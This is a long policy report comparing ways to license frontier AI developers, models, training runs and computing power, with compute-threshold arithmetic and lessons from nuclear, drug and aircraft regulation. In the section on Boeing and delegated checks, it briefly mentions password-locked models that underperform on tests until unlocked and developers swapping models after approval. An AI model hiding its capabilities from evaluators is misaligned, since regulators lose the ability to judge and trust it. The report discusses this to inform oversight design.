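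An office in the Commerce Department could borrow staff and lawyers from the start. Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which set up an institute to test advanced AI in the months after the hearing. It also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already grants and refuses export licenses for advanced chips on national security grounds. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill in December 2024 that would have put an AI review office in the department. But Commerce's main task is to promote American business, and a secretary under pressure to help companies sell might not want to delay a release. NIST is used to voluntary cooperation rather than enforcement, and the Center for AI Policy warned that the export bureau lacked the resources to enforce even its chip controls properly.

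The Energy Department is the strongest candidate for classified testing. It runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and these have supercomputers and scientists with the necessary clearances. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know the right answers, many of which are secret. The department knows much less about consumer deception or unfair hiring, and the president can fire its secretary at will.

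In their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal replaced the independent body of their 2023 framework with the Energy Department, which already had laboratories. According to MacKenzie's summary for an advocacy group, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and direct the department to produce evidence to guide federal oversight.

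## Licensing the developer, the model, the training run or the computing power

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described two stages at which a government could require a license, two months before the hearing where Jon Ossoff asked Brad Smith what exactly a license would be for. A deployment license would allow a developer to release a model widely, and a development license would allow it to create the model at all. Either one could cover an activity, such as a single release, or an entity, meaning the company. The paper's 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not commit them to every claim. The paper recommended licenses only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules could not control, and warned that imposing them on the models of 2023 might be excessive.

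Other industries mostly license at the point of sale. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for AI, because someone can steal or leak a model before its release. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Meta had not released LLaMA to the public, so a license for wide release might not have applied. Companies also use new models internally and show them to paid testers before launch. Some may never launch a model, for example if they sell inventions made with it instead.

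A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. A precedent in biology is the American requirement that laboratories holding certain dangerous germs and toxins register with the government, control who gets access to these materials and admit inspectors, even if they never sell anything.

A legislature could require a development license for the company or for a single training run, and a deployment license for the finished model. It could also license the computing power, as in Microsoft's proposal for licensed data centers.

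### The developer

A developer's license would give a company standing permission to build frontier models, much as a banking license lets a company take deposits without seeking approval for each customer. Regulators would judge the company on how it protects its model weights and research secrets, how it tests models, and who inside it can stop a launch. An inspector can check all this before a training run begins, when there is no model to test.

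Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and watch closely how companies apply them. They argued that safety practices were still new and detailed rules would soon be out of date, so regulators should add more specific rules as knowledge improved. Principles suit a company license, since an inspector can discuss a company's methods with it over several years. But they make a license harder to refuse, because the applicant can reasonably ask what exactly it failed to do.

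*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating companies. It takes no position on whether the companies should need licenses. Their duties could range from publishing safety information to something like nuclear regulation, with operating licenses and continuous inspection.

They mainly argued that many dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's secret training method and use it to build its own model, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. They also imagined a developer with two models. One is highly skilled at acting on its own but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, while the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. An examiner who tested each model separately might pass both, even though they would be dangerous together.

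Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, usually doesn't become riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks works for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer keeps changing the model and its safeguards, but it works less well for published weights, which the developer no longer controls.

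Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration, and estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that combined several tests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

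Revenue is fairly easy to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities. But it only measures sales, and a new laboratory with rich backers could spend $900 million on a powerful model before earning anything. That laboratory would escape both Anthropic's tests and the one from Ball and Ramakrishnan. Research spending is closer to the activity that creates the risk, but the figure is easier to dispute, because accountants have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research.

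A company could also split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. Both points seem right.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would needlessly cover some companies, such as one that spent $1 billion on many modest general-purpose models. The companies it leaves out are a bigger worry. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that regulating the biggest spenders might not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they had no very good answer for developers below the threshold.

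### The model

A license for a model would permit its release, perhaps with conditions on who may use it. Smith compared this kind of approval regulation to certifying an airliner. An examiner has better evidence about a model than about a developer or a training run, because the finished product can be tested. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to look for dangerous capabilities and check how well the developer could control the model. The results would determine whether the developer could release it freely, only with safeguards or not at all.

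A model, unlike an airliner, can change a great deal after the examination. A customer can improve its performance by training it further on specialized data, connecting it to a search engine, or telling it to think step by step. Developers also build new products by combining and modifying old models. A licensing law would therefore have to define when a changed model becomes a new one. Requiring a license for every small change would force companies to wait for approval before fixing a security flaw, but requiring one only for large changes would let them split a large change into several small steps to avoid licensing.

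Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report regularly on new capabilities in any of its systems and disclose any decision likely to increase those capabilities substantially. The requirement would not depend on whether the company called the result a new model or an update. This approach works for disclosure but is harder to apply to a model license, which has to specify what it covers.

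A licensing law must also define which models need a license. Altman preferred to define them by their dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that such a rule would give developers a reason not to test for those capabilities. A company that never tests whether its model can help make a weapon would have no result requiring it to apply for a license.

Anderljung and colleagues considered letting regulators exempt any model that they expected to perform worse than one already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. This rule is close to Altman's later phrase about models "previously shown to be safe". Regulators could exempt more models as they tested more. But it is hard to predict which model will perform worse. A developer might use less computing power than a rival and still end up with the more dangerous model, because it had better data or a more efficient algorithm.

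A model license is most likely to be unnecessary for people who adapt somebody else's model. A hospital that trains an approved model further on its own records has technically made a new model, but probably not a dangerous one. A developer could also avoid examination by keeping its model private. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of a company that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets and never has to apply for a license because it never releases the model.

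### The training run

A license for a training run would permit one computation that the developer had described in advance, so the evidence for granting it has to be a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues suggested experiments on small versions of the planned model, with more frequent tests during the run if the forecast was worrying. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a flowchart from a research program at the University of Cambridge, would have developers train larger models in steps. They would submit checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) to outside evaluators and log them with the national regulator. A regulator that can stop the run partway through does not need to be as sure of the forecast at the start.

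Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need permission. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example and calculated that a run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) used the same number for one of its risk tiers and listed requirements for training separately from those for deployment. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on British policy by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes requiring a training license above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much.

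A training run's FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The following examples use this rule to show which runs would cross the thresholds above.

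| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those parameters count.

The time a training run takes depends on the data center's computing speed. A center with roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which developers were using in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10²⁰ FLOP per second at full speed. Chips are often idle until data reaches them, so the center might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days, and 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days. An inspector who learned of an unlicensed run from a complaint or a quarterly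 report would probably arrive after it had finished.

The threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can reach the same capability after two years with a ninth of the computation. A model that once took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and would no longer need a license under a 10²⁶ threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to new models' scores on standard tests, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

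Lowering the threshold would cover developers who might not be able to afford compliance. Anderljung and colleagues liked the 10²⁶ figure partly because anyone who could afford such a run could also afford to comply with the rules. At unchanged prices, a run one-ninth the size of a $100 million run would cost about $11 million, which many more companies and some universities could pay. If the threshold stays where it is, more developers cross it each year as chips become cheaper, and officials spend their time on models that are no longer near the frontier. A legislature has to choose between licensing all models above a fixed level of danger, which means licensing more and more people, and licensing only those near the frontier, which means ignoring models that would have needed a license a few years earlier. If the danger is a biological weapon, a fixed level makes more sense, because the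 weapon does not become less deadly when better models appear.

Since 2024 the size of a training run has also become a poorer guide to what the model can do. That September OpenAI released o1, which works through a question at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a California bill of that year. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

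Part of the problem is which computation the law counts. Developers once spent roughly 99 percent of a run's computation on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow. A law could count those stages too, but Caputo (2025) described a more serious problem. Regulators could track pretraining by the resources it used, and its size roughly predicted how large an advance to expect, but there was increasing evidence that this period was ending. Even if a law counts every operation in reinforcement learning, officials may not know how much a given total will improve a model.

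A training threshold does not count the computation a model uses at run time, after training is over. Models like o1 give better answers when they use more computation to respond, so a customer who pays for more computing may get better performance from a model than the examiner saw. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed in an October 2024 lecture that this kind of reasoning was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. That figure may be too high, since his employer sells these models, but even a gain one hundredth as large would equal more than six years of threefold annual improvement.

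Developers can also make a small model more capable through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on training a LLaMA model to imitate ChatGPT in this way, though later research suggested that models trained this way did not match the larger model's abilities. If the 500-billion-parameter model in the table taught the 30-billion-parameter one, the student's own training would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the total including the teacher's training would be about 1.24 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds.

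*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the computation behind the teacher model and the computation used to select and prepare data. It would also count repeated work and abandoned versions of a model, because developers could otherwise leave much of their effort out of the total. However, it would exclude open resources, so a developer could presumably avoid the threshold by training its model with a teacher whose weights somebody else had published.

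Open weights can also undermine a compute threshold without distillation. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stay below a 10²⁶ threshold and publish the weights. Anyone could then train the model for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fairly small run, and have a model above the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. This would help, but it would also put duties on academic and volunteer projects that the threshold was supposed to spare.

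The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and including a way to update it. Under a licensing law, a developer would have to apply for a training run above the threshold, and officials would then judge the developer's other evidence. They could quickly approve a large but harmless model, but they would not examine a dangerous model that fell below the threshold.

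A mixed rule might work better. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered one in which a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP brings the whole company under regulation, including its smaller models. Under this rule, a regulator could have examined o1-mini if OpenAI had trained any other model above the threshold. The rule would still not cover a company that made only small models, however capable they were.

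### The computing power

A license for computing power would allow a company to operate a large data center or rent out its chips. The applicant would show how it secures the building, how many chips it has and how it checks its customers. Regulators could inspect these more easily than a forecast of a model's abilities. Unlike a model's weights, which Nvidia's William Dally said would fit on a USB drive, a data center stays in one place and uses a great deal of electricity.

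The customer checks come from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to find out who is opening an account and to report suspicious transactions. Schuett and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by J. Egan and L. Heim to apply such rules to companies that rent out computing power. Under a licensing law, a cloud provider could first confirm the customer's identity and find out who controls the company. It would then calculate the largest training run the customer could complete with the rented chips. If that run was above the threshold, the provider would ask for a training license and refuse the job without one. In AI:FAR's flowchart, the provider also blocks training when a developer lacks permission.

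A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer could perform without reading the customer's data. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips run at 40 percent of capacity. The provider may not know whether the customer is training a language model or simulating the weather, so it would have to ask, and the customer could lie. Customers could also divide a job among ten providers so that each saw only a tenth of it, or open accounts through shell companies. Providers could catch some of this by sharing records, but that would reduce their customers' privacy. A developer that owns its data center has no outside provider to monitor it, so the data center itself would need a license.

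ControlAI combined these ideas with a training license. In its plan *A Narrow Path*, the opening measures are meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the controls in place while scientists learned how to build powerful AI safely. ControlAI's brief divides the licensing system into three parts:

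- A training license would cover runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable one.
- A compute license would cover cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and check their customers.
- An application license would cover developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if they did not significantly improve its capabilities.

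The application license addresses the hospital's problem, since adapting a model to medical records would normally qualify for automatic approval. Someone would still have to decide whether an improvement was significant, and the brief gives no test for that. ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds, since computation alone will not identify every dangerous model.

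ControlAI's compute threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is very low. About 100 H100 chips can reach it, but at 40 percent use they would need nearly eight years to complete the 10²⁵ FLOP that requires a training license. The compute license would therefore cover many universities and ordinary companies that could not train a frontier model. The law would also have to specify how to measure speed, because the same chip performs more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers. A low threshold does make it harder to assemble a large run from small data centers. A higher one, such as 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, would exempt most small operators, and a data center of that size would still need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent use.

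Licensing computing power has a clear advantage over licensing training because data centers also run finished models. Officials could limit the computation a customer uses to run a model, which a training threshold does not cover. The essay *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would perform only a licensed amount of training or run-time computation and then stop until they received new permission. If each permission covered only a small amount, officials could turn off a model by withholding the next one. A lost connection or a mistake at the licensing office could also turn it off, so a hospital or power company that relied on the model would need some protection against such accidents.

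Inspectors would also need to check what license holders told them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run, the safety tests and their results, and the size of the computing resources among the claims that a verification system might confirm. Data centers are also the obvious place to enforce an international limit, without which a developer refused a license in one country could rent chips in another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed limits on the FLOP used in training runs, which governments would verify by tracking chips.

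All these checks depend on powerful models continuing to need a lot of hardware. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. At the threefold rate, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, and a data center at ControlAI's limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second could finish the run in four months.

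## Nuclear, drug and aircraft licensing as models for AI

In Senate hearings in 2023, Lindsey Graham compared an AI license to a nuclear reactor license, Gary Marcus compared it to the approval of a medicine, and Brad Smith compared it to the certification of an airliner. American regulators have run all three systems for decades, so both supporters and critics of AI licensing can point to how they have worked.

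### Permission to run a reactor

About 98 percent of the nuclear plants operating in the United States went through a two-step licensing process, according to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains both steps in its 2020 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The company first applies for a construction permit. Its safety analysis report describes the design and the site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and identifies the features that would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and study the plant's effects on the environment. An independent advisory committee also reviews the application. Before the NRC can grant the permit, a board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing, which members of the public can petition to join as full parties.

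The permit lets the company build the plant but not run it. To get an operating license, the company submits a final report on the finished design, the operating procedures and the emergency plans. The staff and the committee review the plant again, and anyone whose interests it might affect can ask for another hearing.

Under this process, a company could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get permission to switch it on. The industry's trade association, NEI, says this worry led the NRC to create the combined license in 1989. A combined license covers construction and, with conditions, operation. The application lists the inspections and tests the company will carry out and the criteria for passing them. Once the company has built the plant, the NRC checks the results against these criteria, and the public can ask for a hearing only on whether the plant meets them. The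 NRC can also approve a site for 10 to 20 years or certify a standard design for 15 years, so that it doesn't have to settle the same questions again for every plant.

An AI developer would face a similar risk if the law required separate licenses for training and release, since it could spend heavily on a model and then be unable to sell it. The combined license suggests a remedy in agreeing on the release tests before training starts, but somebody would then have to write those tests before the model exists.

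The legal standard for a reactor is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a phrase the Atomic Energy Act does not define or quantify. The NRC presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with the detailed regulations, but it can demand more if it decides they are not enough. It can also reopen a certified design on this ground. The vague standard is workable because engineers have spent decades writing the specific rules behind it. A new AI agency could start with an equally vague standard, but it would not yet have such rules.

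Reactor reviews are slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its design certification application. The NRC's technical review then took about three and a half years, ending in 2020, and the certification became final in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Formal refusals are rare, though in 2022 the NRC turned down Oklo's application because the company hadn't supplied enough information. Many more applicants give up. According to an old NRC brochure, written when 103 plants were running, about 100 others had begun licensing and never completed it.

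### Permission to sell a drug

The FDA controls a drug before it goes on sale, because a company needs permission to test it on people. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for certifying AI models, describes the process. After laboratory and animal studies, the company sends the FDA its plan for human trials, which the agency reviews for up to 30 days. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients and often compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A phase can last from a few months to four years, and the whole series can take a decade.

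The company then files a marketing application with all its results, and a team of FDA experts has 6 to 10 months to decide. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA reviews the new data every 6 to 12 months.

Salvador reports that the median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the FDA was approving many more. Only about one drug in ten that enters human trials reaches the market, but the FDA approves most of the marketing applications it receives because companies abandon weak drugs earlier. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, which is small next to the cost of development. Estimates of that cost, including drugs that fail, range from under $1 billion to more than $2 billion.

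### Permission to build an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives an aircraft maker a type certificate for a design and a production certificate for manufacturing copies of it. For a type certificate, the company and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of these come from federal regulations and are very specific. Salvador gives the example of emergency lights, which must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32 such conditions.

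The company and the FAA then agree on a plan that matches each requirement to a test or an analysis. The company runs the ground and flight tests, and the FAA repeats a sample of them and has its own pilots fly the plane. A completely new type can take five to nine years to certify. There is no useful approval rate, because the company and the FAA usually keep working until the design passes.

The FAA's certification service has about 1,400 staff, too few to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees review tests and approve documents on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

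### A certification process for AI models

Salvador based his plan for AI mainly on aircraft certification, because a new model, like a new plane, goes through design, an expensive build, testing and then years of use. He proposed a Federal AI Administration inside the Energy Department. A developer would first report how much computation it planned to use, and any model above 10²⁶ FLOP would go through the agency's process. The agency could also include a smaller model with an unusual design.

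Before training, the developer would describe the model, its data and its intended users. It would also forecast the model's test scores at several checkpoints during the run, with an error range for each. A board of officials and independent experts would decide whether the forecasts were reasonable and whether the data center was secure enough for a model that capable. Salvador noticed that this would reward honest forecasting. A developer that forecast too high would have to pay for security it didn't need, while one that forecast too low would risk having to stop the run partway through.

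If the model scored outside the predicted range during training, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps improve its security. If the model had already matched the best existing models a third of the way through, the board could pause the run. The developer and regulators would also write the certification basis and plan the tests during training. Aircraft makers and the FAA do this before testing a plane, but Salvador thought it could be done during a training run because the run lasts months.

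After training, the developer would run the tests and argue from the results that the model met every requirement. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat some of the tests, without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could either change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it to a narrower group of users. A successful applicant would receive a "deployment card" listing the permitted uses, and every other use would be illegal. Inspections, incident reports and new capability tests would continue as long as the model was in use.

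Salvador then graded twelve practical obstacles to his own plan. He called three of them shallow, meaning solvable, including illegal training runs, because the necessary data centers are hard to hide. He couldn't judge four, including whether an agency could hire enough experts. He called the other five deep:

- A company might secretly use an unapproved model, for example inside the firm.
- Nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements.
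- Nobody knows how to prove reliably that a model meets each one.
- The compute threshold will go out of date.
- The process might slow American companies enough to cost them their lead.

The second and third of these are the most serious, because they concern what the examination would cover. Salvador worked out who would submit which document and when, but an agency opened now would not know what to put in the certification basis. He accepted this, and urged researchers to improve their tests and policymakers to start writing the requirements before any such law took effect.

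### What researchers took from the drug regulator

Salvador relied heavily on a 2024 paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell about the pitfalls and plausibility of approval regulation for frontier AI. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA. He and Ezell argued that an approval regulator sets a higher standard than companies would set for themselves, so companies do more testing. But they doubted that the FDA's methods would transfer easily. Salvador quoted them as describing an "inapposite mapping" between AI and a world of "large samples and well-defined risks".

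Sarah Myers West and Anna Lenhart wrote the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Lenhart had told WIRED in 2023 that she got stuck on licensing. The report grew out of discussions among experts, and the two did not try to make them agree. One of the experts, Amy Kapczynski, had argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, licensing leads companies to produce the evidence that the agency then judges. The AI Now Institute also considered control over sales a much stronger motive to obey than fines, which rich technology companies can budget for each year.

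The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, studied the FDA's process for medical devices. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, Stein and Dunlop explained why they favored approval gates, where a developer cannot continue until the regulator agrees. They wanted the developer to carry the burden of proof because it knows far more about its model than anybody else. They also pointed to the FDA's power to inspect a company's data and systems at will, and its requirement that companies report failures to a central registry.

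### Where the comparisons hold

A nuclear reactor can cause a disaster in only a few ways, most of which involve overheated fuel and escaping radiation. Engineers can calculate what would happen if a pump stopped. Aircraft rules also address accidents that people have seen or can easily imagine. One rule requires that flight attendants have an emergency way to enter the cockpit in case both pilots pass out. The dangers of a frontier model are harder to list. Carpenter and Ezell warned of what they called the Lucretius problem, in which regulators assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones. Salvador added that safeguards that work individually might fail together.

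Theft is an exception, because security experts know a lot about how people break into computers. Mark and Scher suggested borrowing the NRC's requirement for built-in safety features. For AI, these could include keeping a model's computers off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the weights out. The nuclear comparison therefore works better for a developer's security than for a model's behavior.

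A general-purpose model differs from a drug most in its range of uses, since the FDA approves a drug for a particular condition. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* concluded that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications and might be impossible to apply to the underlying model. Salvador would set different requirements for models depending on who could use them, such as trusted employees or the public, which helps with access but not with the range of uses. Drug regulation has a smaller version of the same problem, since American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered. The FDA tolerates this partly because a trained doctor makes the decision, while a chatbot's users usually have nobody in that role.

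A drug trial also has an endpoint, a result the company promises to measure, such as how many patients are alive after five years. Some safety rules are just as exact. The FAA will license a commercial space launch only if its expected number of casualties is no more than one per 10,000 launches. AI researchers have no reliable way to calculate such a figure for a model, and many of their standard tests become useless within a few years because models get nearly everything right. Salvador thought a regulator might do without a number by requiring developers to reduce each risk as far as reasonably practicable. That gives an official some basis for refusing a license, although the applicant could argue about what is practicable.

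The FDA can approve a drug with severe side effects if it cures a worse disease. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argued that regulators should judge safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy had concentrated on risk. Judging both is a good idea, but it makes the decision harder. A model that finds security holes in software is useful both to people repairing them and to people exploiting them, and no trial can measure in advance which group will benefit more.

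AI developers change their models far more often than drug companies change a pill. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that use AI, of which it had approved more than 800 by 2024. A manufacturer can now submit, along with the device, a plan that describes which updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. This looks like the most useful idea to borrow for model licenses, because a developer could fix a security flaw at once but would need fresh approval for a large gain in capability. Such a plan would not cover everything, and *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* recommends repeated checks wherever a hospital uses an AI tool, and special methods for evaluating language models.

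The last difference is how easily the product can be recalled. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous medicine of 1937, and they recovered 234 gallons. While a model stays on its developer's computers, it is easier to recall than the medicine was, but it becomes much harder to recall once other people have its weights. The case for approval before release is therefore strongest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish or thieves are likely to steal.

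### Boeing and delegated checks

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main warning about letting a company check its own product. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

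Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the FAA. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development without properly informing some of the officials who needed to know. Salvador notes that in 2014 the company had persuaded the FAA to waive one of the requirements. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

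An AI regulator would face even more pressure to delegate. Only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, according to Salvador, and the companies pay better. He suggested that trusted developers could supply many of the automated tests, while the agency employed a few senior experts. This would save money but would also recreate the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

Cheating may be easier with AI too. Volkswagen put software in 11 million vehicles to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it performs like a weaker model until someone enters the password. A company could also submit one model for approval and release another.

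Supporters of licensing reply that the FAA needed to supervise Boeing more closely, and that this is no reason to drop certification. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for delegated work. Salvador would add secret repeat tests and protection for whistleblowers, since a Volkswagen employee told regulators about the software. He also used Carpenter and Ezell's argument that drug companies behave well because their profits depend on future approvals. Boeing seldom needs approval for a new type of aircraft, but an AI company needs a better model every year or so, so it has to keep its regulator's trust. This is plausible, though the pressure to release models quickly also gives the company a reason to hide a bad test result.

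Salvador also defended the FAA by its results, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. The number is impressive, but it excludes the 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad on foreign airlines. In January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people, but that was a failure of air traffic safety, not of the airliner's certification.

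### Nuclear power and the cost of delay

Critics of licensing prefer to cite nuclear power. Only three new reactors entered commercial service in the United States between 1997 and 2024. *Nuclear Licensing* (Lochbaum, 2014) explained that each step of the two-step licensing process was a legal proceeding that opponents could use to challenge a plant. An official who approves a dangerous reactor may lose their career, but hardly anyone notices the clean electricity lost when a reactor is rejected or delayed. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious.

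Defenders can answer that many companies got licenses and still did not build. In January 2017 the NRC's *New Reactors* page listed six projects with combined licenses, but only two were under construction. *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, by Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, reports that the owners of one of the two, in South Carolina, abandoned it after spending nearly $10 billion, and that the other, in Georgia, ran years late and cost more than twice the original $14 billion estimate. Salvador mentioned another explanation, the general stagnation of electricity generation.

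This reply shows that licensing was not the only obstacle, but it doesn't absolve the regulator. The Georgia project's license took almost four years, and safety rules also raise construction costs, so a licensed company may still be unable to afford to build its plant.

A similar delay would hurt an AI company more. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a four-year review is short compared with its working life. A frontier model may lead its rivals for less than a year, and even an 11-month review, the FDA's median, could leave it out of date by the time it is released. Salvador expected AI reviews to be quicker, because researchers can repeat a computer test far faster than a clinical trial. He also expected few applications, because developers were then releasing a new generation every one or two years. They have since begun to release models much more often.

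The argument continued in 2026, when the White House considered drug-style approval for AI models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues for voluntary testing and for giving cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models so they can fix weaknesses. A license granted in stages could also give defenders early access. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* says that companies have already broken their voluntary promises.

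Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency more time and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency approved it. The older rule would suit AI companies, because an agency could not block a model by failing to answer. But if the agency had too few experts to finish its tests in 60 days, the most complicated models would be the most likely to go on sale without proper testing.

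## Draft licensing laws of 2024 and 2025

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 was one page long. Six months later the Center for AI Policy, which had suggested details for that framework, published a complete bill for any member of Congress to introduce. The group had wanted such a law from the start. Its first appeal for staff, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, describes a federal authority that would monitor hardware and license frontier development.

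The Center for AI Policy had posted the text by March 11, 2024, on its page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which linked it to a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI. The Center formally launched the draft on April 9 with the press release *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### A new agency, four tiers and four permits

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the text section by section and called it forceful, flawed and thoughtful. By his account, senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. In return, the agency could hire faster than usual and offer higher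 pay for many jobs.

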